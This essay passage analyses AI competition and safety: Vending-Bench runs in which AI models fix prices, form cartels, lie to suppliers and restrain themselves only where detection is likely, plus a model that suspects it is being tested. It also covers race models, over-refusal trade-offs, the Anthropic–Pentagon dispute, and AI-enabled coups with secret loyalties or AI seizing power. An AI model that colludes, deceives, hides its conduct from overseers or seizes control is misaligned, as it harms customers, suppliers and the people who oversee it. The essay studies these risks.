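A month later, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but lost to both it and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices but no longer showed the deception or power-seeking of its predecessors. It also made expensive mistakes that do not follow from being honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty.

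One of Opus 4.8's weaknesses may have had more to do with scruples. It paid suppliers about twice the price that Opus 4.7, which lied to them, had negotiated. Andon Labs attributed the difference to worse negotiation by Opus 4.8, but did not work out how much of Opus 4.7's discount came from lying.

Unusually for a ruthless method, price-fixing can help a rival that refuses to take part. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Opus 4.8 once raised its main drink prices by about 34% after joining a cartel. If cartel members raise a $2 drink by that much, to $2.68, an outsider can charge $2.60, take most of their customers and earn more on each drink than before.

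Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a result that fits this reasoning. In five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing, and it finished last, behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5, which accepted none. But Fable 5 also did poorly in the single-player version, where it had no rivals to collude with, so it might have lost even without cartels. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

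TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 colluded with rival models in an Arena round in July and came second with about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3 came last with $3,200. The ranking doesn't show whether collusion helped Opus 5, because the three models differ in many other ways.

None of the competitors in the next round was restrained. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models didn't collude, but all of them lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. If the models had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-three chance of one of them winning at least three games,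 though GPT-6 Sol also did best of the three when playing alone.

In one incident, a lie may have saved Opus 5.5 money. It was buying sodas for $1.35 each, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price, which saved 26% on every soda. An honest request to the competitor might have worked too, but Opus 5.5 didn't try one, so we can't tell how much of the saving depended on the lie.

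On the other hand, the highest earner in the single-player version was a model that never lied. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, against $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Sol cost an eighth as much to run as Astra, so Astra may have earned more because it is a larger or more careful model. Still, the result shows that a model can earn the most without lying.

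Of the two most recent Opus models, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned less in single-player runs, with $9,235 against $11,182, but refusing to join cartels can't explain the difference because those runs had nobody to collude with.

### Restraint that depends on being watched

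People need to know why a model holds back if they want to predict how it would behave with more power. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that it was avoiding punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but in the same run it proposed price-fixing as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

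Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easy an offence is to detect rather than how much harm it does. If so, the model would become more ruthless as it got better at hiding its actions. It would then lose very little through restraint, since it would give up only the methods it expected to be caught using.

The models may also behave badly because they don't believe anyone is suffering. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, suspected throughout its year that it was taking a test. The model remembered details of the benchmark from a published paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It ranked twelfth. Suspicion may explain this poor result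 more than scruples do, and a model that recognises a test might also behave better or worse in a real business.

### A test with a restrained rival

Comparing models from different companies mixes up their scruples with their skill. A better experiment would start from a single model:

1. Create two versions of the model, one of which is willing to lie, collude and break agreements while the other isn't.
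2. Have each version run a business alone, in a setting where none of these tactics helps. If one earns more, the training has changed its skill as well as its scruples.
3. Put both versions in the same market for many games, and swap their names and locations halfway through.
4. Repeat the games with suppliers who compare notes and customers who remember a refused refund.
5. Record how much each version earns as well as who wins, since a cartel can enrich its members and still leave an outsider richer.

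The mix of competitors should vary too. A false price quote works best when most quotes are true, so one liar among ninety-nine honest buyers may do very well, but suppliers would ignore all the quotes if all hundred buyers lied. Christiano's case of a small unaligned minority is closer to that of the single liar. The models also shouldn't know when the games will end, because a reputation is worth nothing on the last day.

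Such an experiment would need far more games than Andon Labs has published. If the ruthless version's true win rate against the restrained one were 70%, researchers would need about 47 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it were 55%, they would need about 780. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104, so two copies could play 47 games for roughly $10,000, and 780 games for about $160,000. Many research groups could afford either sum, but even the larger experiment would measure only how much an agent loses by being honest when selling snacks.

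## Can patience and caution win back lost ground?

In a commons, patience is usually a handicap, because an impatient rival can take whatever a patient user leaves. Patience becomes an advantage when ownership is secure, since someone who saves a barrel of oil still has it next year. A majority that has lost ground to reckless or ruthless rivals might therefore hope to regain it slowly by saving more than those rivals do, provided it has enough time before one of them wins or ruins everything.

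### How patient savers come to own everything

In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people will eventually own all the wealth. The economist Robert Becker proved in 1980 that a simple economy settles into this state if nobody can borrow against future wages.

A household keeps its savings steady when its discount factor, multiplied by one plus the rate of return, equals 1. A patient household with a discount factor of 0.97 needs a return of about 3.1%, and an impatient one with a factor of 0.95 needs 5.3%. At a return of 4%, the patient household adds to its savings and the impatient one spends them. As the patient household accumulates capital, the return falls towards 3.1%, which makes saving less attractive to the impatient household until it ends up living on its wages.

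In an interview about saving for centuries before giving to charity (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell said that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright. An investor who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays a tenth of the price to own it from year 100 onwards. If the same ratio holds for the following century, owning it from year 200 costs a hundredth. At those prices, an AI with money worth 1% of all land could buy a tenth of it from year 100 onwards, and the current occupants would hardly notice. But buying that much would raise the price of distant ownership, and courts would have to honour the deal a century later.

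Economists have also studied why the most patient people don't already own everything. In Andolfatto and Redekop's *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (1998), some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience varies at random, so a patient saver's wealth may pass to descendants who spend it. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (2025), Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy in which newcomers keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient own all the capital or others keep some. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy away from the first outcome.

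AI might weaken these limits. An AI that stays in operation has no heirs to waste its fortune. In Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, another limit disappears when machines can do all the work. Today, extra capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital, so accumulation partly corrects the inequality it causes. Under full automation, Trammell expects nearly everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can commit to continuing. One reader objected that the owners will probably be AIs rather than people, because AIs will know more about new kinds of capital. The human majority would then lose the advantage of starting out richest.

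Christiano is hopeful about selection for patience. Selfish wishes mostly concern one's own lifetime, so he expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be the successors of those who care today about what the world will be like then. But such selection favours an AI that wants paperclips in a thousand years as much as a person who wants people to flourish then.

### Is AI more patient than people?

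An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason to prefer early ones, and it doesn't need to spend resources on children. Most people, by contrast, care little about what happens after they die, as Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months has a strong reason to act quickly.

Language models appear patient when they answer questionnaires. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports their answers to a standard set of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate, k, at which a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full amount. For people in a control group, k was 0.013, so a reward lost half its value when it was 77 days away. For Claude and Gemini, k was 0.0016, so a reward lost half its value at 625 days.

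This is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real resources. Two small models' discount rates rose by a factor of about 1.6 when the researchers told them to answer as a heroin user, so the models were partly playing a role. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't fit any consistent pattern of discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated when an impatient human would switch.

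### One loss, or one every year?

In Christiano's saving example, the AI saves its one unit of resources and humans save 9.9 of their 99, so the AI holds about 9% of the resources saved.

He thinks this loss happens only once. After that, the humans' 9.9 units can earn the same returns as the AI's 1 unit, and the ratio between them stays the same. This requires people to spend nothing from the fund. If returns are 10% a year and people instead keep spending nine-tenths of what they earn, their 99 units grow by 1% a year while the AI's single unit grows by 10%, and the AI catches up in about 54 years.

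In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that the loss may happen more than once if people's values are inconsistent over time. Under the questionnaire's formula, for example, a person whose k is 0.013 would take $50 today over $100 in 180 days, because the later sum feels like $30. If both payments are a year further away, the same person prefers to wait for the $100, but will change their mind when the year is up. Each year, someone like this can sincerely plan to start saving the next year. An AI trustee that refused early withdrawals would solve the problem, if people were willing to bind themselves.

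Dai also called Christiano's view "too glib", because even a single loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how much people set aside. If they devoted a hundredth of their resources to the long run instead of a tenth, the AI would get half of the influence, and if they devoted a thousandth, it would get 91%. On reflection, people might wish they had saved far more. Christiano answered that he does worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. He particularly worried that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

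A majority could also recover lost ground by taxing savers, as Christiano suggests. If it took the same fraction of everyone's savings and spent the money, each saver's share of the remainder would stay the same, so it would have to save the money for human purposes instead. With an 89% tax on all long-term savings, the AI would keep 0.11 of the 10.9 units, and its share would return to 1%.

Trammell explains why such a tax would become harder to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At the 100% returns that full automation might allow, this would take about seven months. A tax on consumption is easier to reconcile with growth, but an AI that planned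 to save everything until the competition was over would pay nothing until then.

### Planning within a user's wishes

Dai's objections also concern how well an aligned AI can plan. Christiano hopes to build corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and serves their short-term preferences. But people make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with them will do worse than one that pursues people's deeper goals with superhuman skill. Dai thought this conflict between obedience and long-run success caused many of the failures on Christiano's list.

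Christiano replied that he meant something closer to asking the AI to make money and ensure that its user keeps control of the company and the profits, not instructions such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano explained that an AI trained on such narrow wishes was only a step in the training process. The finished system would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would take into account everything unaligned AIs know.

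In another exchange, Christiano argued that if the user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful, the user's own AI would do better by copying those agents. Dai replied that the user might have no way to act on this expectation. In his example, someone playing chess against a superhuman AI might know that the opponent was getting better positions, but could do nothing about it except hand every move to an AI that simply tried to win.

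Letting the aligned AI decide every move may keep it competitive, but the user then has to approve plans without understanding them. A company owner who authorises an AI to buy whatever will matter in fifty years may be unable to tell a good purchase from a bad one. If she insists on understanding each purchase first, she will lose ground to owners who don't. An aligned coalition may therefore find it harder to be both patient and cautious than to be only patient.

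### Patience against hazard

Suppose a patient coalition holds half of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than its rivals. It will need about 220 years to reach 90%. If there is a 1% chance each year that some gamble ends the competition, by giving a rival a decisive advantage or destroying everything, the coalition has only an 11% chance of reaching 90%.

| Growth advantage, in points a year | Years from 50% to 90% | Chance of getting there at 0.1% yearly hazard | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
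|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 440 | 64% | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 220 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 110 | 90% | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 44 | 96% | 80% | 64% | 41% |

More generally, let M be the factor by which the ratio of the coalition's resources to its rivals' must grow. Going from 50% to 90% takes the ratio from 1 to 9, so M is 9. If g is the growth advantage and h the yearly hazard, the coalition needs about (ln M)/g years, and its chance of lasting that long is about

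M^(−h/g).

For an even chance of reaching 90%, the hazard must be below about a third of the growth advantage. A group that starts with 1% and hopes to reach half needs M to be 99, so for the same chance the hazard must be below about a seventh of its advantage.

Only the ratio of h to g matters, so faster economic growth helps a patient coalition only if the hazard rises by a smaller proportion. Suppose the coalition reinvests all of its income and its rivals reinvest 90%. At a 5% return, the coalition needs about 460 years to increase its share from half to 90%, and with a yearly hazard of 1% it has a 1% chance of lasting that long. In an automated economy with 100% returns, the same reinvestment rates would shorten the wait to 43 years and raise the chance to 65%. But if new technologies also made the yearly hazard ten times higher, the chance would fall back to about 1%.

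The hazard might fall as reckless rivals lose ground. Suppose it is 2% times the rivals' share, so that it starts at 1%. The coalition's chance of reaching a 90% share is then 31% instead of 11%, and a coalition that starts with a 99% share would have a 98% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. But small groups have the most to gain from an all-or-nothing gamble, so the hazard may fall much more slowly than the rivals' share.

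Uncertainty about the hazard also improves the odds. Trammell pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that when nobody knows how safe or profitable saving will be, most of its expected value comes from the optimistic cases. If the yearly hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it averages 1%, but the coalition has a 51% chance of surviving 220 years because there is a 50% chance that it faces no hazard at all.

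Some hazards affect only the savers. Trammell took a quick look at long-lived foundations and religious orders and estimated that they lose their money or abandon their original aims at a rate of about 0.5% a year. Medieval orders that began with vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later. Islamic charitable trusts (waqfs) came to own a large part of the economy in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Persia before governments seized many of them. A coalition with many separate funds can treat such losses as slower growth. If its rivals don't suffer them, a 0.5% yearly loss halves a one-point advantage in annual growth.

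The coalition can also use some of its wealth to reduce the shared hazard. If this cut its growth advantage from 1 point to 0.5 but lowered the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of reaching 90% would rise from 11% to 64%, even though getting there would take twice as long. But if one patient group pays for everyone's safety, less patient groups may contribute less and grow at its expense. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, notes that a patient giver has to consider how its spending affects what other givers do.

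### What caution gains

Patience means giving weight to the future, whereas caution means avoiding risks and checking before acting. A patient AI that wanted to make paperclips could still be reckless if it thought a gamble would let it make them for a billion years.

The most obvious benefit of caution is avoiding ruin. Suppose a coalition with 99% of resources could use a new method immediately, with a 5% chance of destroying everything, or test it for three years and reduce the chance to 1%. If it had no rivals, it would lose almost nothing by waiting, because a few years hardly matter on the timescale of space colonisation.

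Caution also gives people time to choose better aims. Two hundred years ago, a donor who wanted to save lives couldn't have known to buy bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew about germs. A coalition can learn such things while its AI gathers flexible influence, so thinking about what to do with the universe needn't slow its growth much. But the world has to be very safe in the meantime. Dai quoted Christiano as expecting people to settle a difficult question of this kind before using most of the universe's resources, "say within 1000 years". At a hazard of 0.1% a year, people would have a 37% chance of lasting that long, and raising the chance to 90% would require cutting the hazard to about 0.01% a year.

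Restraint can also attract allies, who have less to fear from a group that won't gamble with their lives. If this raised a coalition's share from 50% to 60%, the gain would equal that from about 41 years of growing one percentage point a year faster than its rivals. The coalition gets this benefit only if it gives evidence of its caution, so it may have to let others inspect its projects.

### What delay costs

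Safety tests have to come before a method is used, so this kind of caution can slow growth. Suppose the 99% coalition stops growing during three years of tests while the other 1% doubles every year. The rival's holdings grow eightfold, and the coalition's share falls to 92.5%. Allowing for the remaining 1% risk, the coalition can expect 91.6% of the original prize, compared with 94% if it had used the method immediately. A two-year test with the same result would still be worthwhile, because the expected share would be 95%.

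Few tests would require the coalition to stop growing. If its holdings grew by 50% a year with older methods during three years of testing, its expected share would be 96.7%, higher than if it rushed ahead. But it would regain lost share slowly. After three years without growth, it would need about 208 years of growing one percentage point faster to get back to 99%, and at a yearly hazard of 1% it would have only a 12% chance of lasting that long.

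Delay does the most harm when whoever arrives first keeps everything. If two groups launch equally fast probes from the same place, the group that launches ten years later finds every galaxy already occupied. The later group could still overtake its rival on long journeys if it used the time to build faster probes. Over a billion light-years, a probe that was faster by one part in 100 million would make up the ten years, but the rival would still reach nearby stars first.

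People may also be unable to put some decisions off until they are wiser. Dai suggests that some have to be made early, as measured by how much thinking has taken place rather than by how much time has passed. He draws on the idea of commitment races, in which an agent that learns too much about its rival before committing may end up giving in. If this also applies to bargains with distant civilisations, a coalition that spent centuries competing with unaligned AI might weaken its bargaining position just through what it learned.

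Finnveden replied that most thinking should be harmless. Research on better cooling for computers, for instance, hardly affects bargaining with anyone. If lessons from the competition turned out to be a problem, people could forbid their AI to bargain with other worlds and commit to replacing it afterwards with one that had learned nothing from the competition and would start from what people knew when they wrote its code. People would have to make that commitment before they learned anything from the competition, and still keep it after centuries of learning reasons they might want to break it.

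## What if reckless people direct obedient AI?

Intent-aligned AI tries to do whatever its principal wants, so it acts on the principal's appetite for risk. The principal is the person or organization whose instructions the AI follows. If the principal would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone in return for a fortune, the AI will help them take that risk.

A gamble that risks ruin for everyone is equally dangerous whether a paperclip maximiser takes it or a person tells a very capable AI assistant to take it. Yet Christiano's argument would count that person on the human side, among the 99 groups with aligned AI. As with Herd's AGI owners, the danger grows with the number of people who might give such an order, but a reckless person can also ruin everyone without attacking anyone.

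### Why would anyone give the order?

Suppose the head of an AI company tells its AI to skip the safety tests on a new system and release it tomorrow. She may be indifferent to other people and think great wealth is worth a 5% chance of dying along with everyone else, or she may even want the disaster. She may believe the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 5%. Or she may want to finish the tests but expect a less careful rival to release its system first.

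What would stop a reckless person depends on why she is reckless, even if she gives her AI the same order in each case. If she is overconfident, an honest AI can tell her the real risk, and she may listen. If she fears a rival, she needs some assurance that the rival will wait too. If she is indifferent, she already knows the risk, but a large enough personal penalty might deter her. If she wants a disaster, the only remedy is to take away her means of causing one.

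These motives also mix. Someone who expects to get rich has a reason to believe the optimistic estimate, and people can use a rival's progress as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

### A race to build the first AI

Pressure from rivals is the easiest of these motives to model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

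A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, we can find the safety level at which none of them gains by changing course:

1. All the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
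2. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
3. If the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/n.
4. The gain and the cost are equal when s = μ/(en). If that is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

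A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader instead chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking.

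The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
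| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Halving enmity makes the race safer, and so does a high μ, which means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak.

Ignorance is the safest state in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public benchmarks now show developers roughly how far ahead or behind they are, so the last column probably describes today's race better. Developers could keep their progress secret, but that would make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

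The model is a simple one, with one race and one winner, and it assumes that safety work always slows development. But a company whose customers won't buy unreliable systems might gain ground by testing more. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing races, but they aren't forecasts.

### One gambler in the race

All the teams in this model judge the danger correctly and have the same values. Suppose instead that one of two teams is a gambler that takes no precautions. Let μ be 2 and enmity be 1, and assume neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Two ordinary teams would both choose complete safety, and there would be no disaster. But the gambler beats a fully careful rival 87.5% of the time, and each of its wins causes a disaster.

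The careful team can't do much about this by copying the reckless one. Its best response is to cut its safety to two-thirds, which raises its chance of winning from 12.5% to 22%. But its AI would then fail a third of the time, so the world's chance of avoiding disaster rises only from 12.5% to about 15%.

Overconfidence is nearly as bad. Suppose one team believes that cutting corners is half as dangerous as it is, and each team correctly anticipates the other's safety level. The overconfident team chooses a safety level of 0.53 and its rival chooses 0.84. The overconfident team wins 64% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 36%. If both teams make the same mistake, both drop all precautions and disaster is certain, although each team thinks the chance of disaster is only 50%.

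When only one team is overconfident, it gets a working AI 34% of the time, compared with 30% for a rival that judges the danger correctly. If both had judged the danger correctly, each would have had a 50% chance. Overconfidence helps a team beat its rival but leaves both worse off, and investors who back whoever is ahead will tend to fund overconfident teams.

An overconfident actor can also gain outright when the losses are private. Suppose two equally matched companies want a market worth 10, and fighting over it would cost each of them 6. A company that knows the odds expects to lose 1 by fighting, so it stays out if its rival is certain to enter. A company that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning expects to gain 2 from a fight, so it enters regardless, and gets the whole 10 if its rival knows the odds. When two overconfident companies meet, they fight and lose 1 each on average, so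 overconfidence is most profitable when few companies have it.

### Should the AI restrain its principal?

Developers could build AI that simply follows instructions, AI that follows them unless they would cause grave harm, or AI that acts on its own values.

The best argument for plain obedience is that people can correct their mistakes. Herd expects developers to prefer it partly for this reason. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that nobody foresaw that the industrial revolution would change the climate. An AI with fixed values might also have side effects that nobody foresaw, and people might be unable to change it once they noticed. People also disagree about which values are right. An obedient AI leaves those disagreements to voters, courts and legislators, who can remove a bad official or change a bad law but may act too late if a reckless order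 takes effect within hours.

An AI that refuses to cause grave harm would stop some reckless orders from being carried out. Refusing is a fairly modest use of power, because the AI doesn't take control of anything and whoever gave the order can still act without it. Refusal would help most against people who are indifferent or destructive, since warning them of the risk doesn't stop them.

Refusal works less well if the principal can ask another AI. If four suppliers' models each refuse a reckless order 80% of the time, independently, a principal who tries all four has a 59% chance of finding one that obeys. The AI will also refuse some orders it should follow. If one order in 10,000 is gravely reckless, and the AI refuses 99% of those and 1% of all the others, it will make about a hundred mistaken refusals for every one that prevents a disaster. A hospital or an army might reasonably decide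 that it couldn't rely on such a system.

An AI with its own values could also handle dangers that nobody thought to list. Another commenter in the same discussion proposed an artificial conscience modelled on that of a good and wise person. The commenter expected "good" AI to have to fight "bad" AI sooner or later, and thought a conscience would limit the damage to bystanders. The first commenter replied that if people opposed stopping dangerous AI projects, an AI with a conscience might decline to override them, and the projects would continue. If it did override them, the commenter argued, people would no longer regard it as good.

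The advocate of a conscience hoped that people would still be able to shut the AI down, but then a reckless principal could do so too. Refusal has the same problem. A principal who can remove a restraint isn't really bound by it, while one who can't has lost some power to the AI or to whoever trained it. A short list of refusals, written in public and shared by all the major suppliers, seems the least bad compromise. It gives developers less power than a full set of values would, and leaves a reckless customer with fewer alternative suppliers.

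### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic's attempt to limit a very powerful principal led to a dispute. The company supplies its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It had few objections to military work in general. Its chief executive wrote in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that it had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks.

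In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

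Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth made the designation under two laws.

The two limits were contractual, so this wasn't a case of an AI refusing an order. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models. In 2025, however, the commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

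The government's best argument is about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department rather than a technology company, according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

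Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak standard when the law is older than the technology, because an order can be both legal and reckless. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it was trying to withhold its own product from two uses, not to stop the military from pursuing them.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic, the alleged saboteur. Lin set aside one designation and blocked the wider ban.

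On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which the majority held that the 2018 law behind this designation covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations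 to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and risking designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

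The appeals judges were right that whoever trains a model has lasting influence over its users, even without an off switch. But the case also shows that restraint can be costly for a developer. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the company says the designation cost it billions in business. If other suppliers decide they can't afford to refuse, the only limit on what AI will do for a government will be what that government considers lawful.

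### Seizing power without accomplices

Both uses that Anthropic refused could let a government do with software what has so far taken thousands of people. Those people are an important restraint on reckless leaders. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Suppose an illegal plan needs ten officials, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to take part. If they decide independently, the plan has an 11% chance of getting everyone it needs. If AI can do the work of eight of them, that chance rises to 64%.

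In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) studied how a small group, or even one person, might use AI that surpasses top human experts to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that established democracies are vulnerable too. A leader could replace people with AI that is loyal to him. Someone could also train a widely used system to have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or keep for himself the best systems for designing weapons, hacking and planning.

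AI that refuses to help with a coup would restore some of the lost restraint. But while soldiers may disagree about an unlawful order, a thousand copies of one model will probably all give the same answer, so the plot would either fail completely or meet no resistance from the AI, depending on whether the refusal training worked. Refusal also offers little protection against the head of an AI project who controls the training and can secretly add an exception for himself.

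Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. If each of three providers' models had a 30% chance of joining a coup, and the plotters needed all three, their chance of getting them would be under 3%, compared with 30% if there were only one provider. This assumes that the three chances are independent, which they may not be if developers train their models in similar ways. It also assumes that the plotters can't replace a model that refuses with one that obeys, whereas Hegseth could turn to other vendors.

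If a leader attempts a coup with AI he believes is obedient, the AI could also take power instead of him. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily have people supervise it. If he is overconfident about its loyalty, he might remove everyone who could have stopped the AI.

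## Can a majority stop reckless strategies instead of copying them?

Soldiers who refuse to join a coup can defeat it without staging one of their own. Christiano points out that a large coalition can likewise stop a minority instead of copying its strategy, and he thinks it may have to when its rivals have fewer scruples.

Stopping a rival is most attractive when copying its strategy would add to the danger. But even a majority that owns 99% of everything can act too late or fail to act.

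### What stopping someone requires

To stop a reckless act, the majority has to notice it early enough, find out who is responsible, agree to respond and have the means to do so. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is only 66%. To reach 95% overall, the majority would need about 98.7% at every step.

For a coalition with scruples, the hardest part of stopping a reckless group may be agreeing to act. Members may dispute the evidence, and some may be profiting from the group's recklessness. Even those who accept the evidence may hesitate to use force against a group that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

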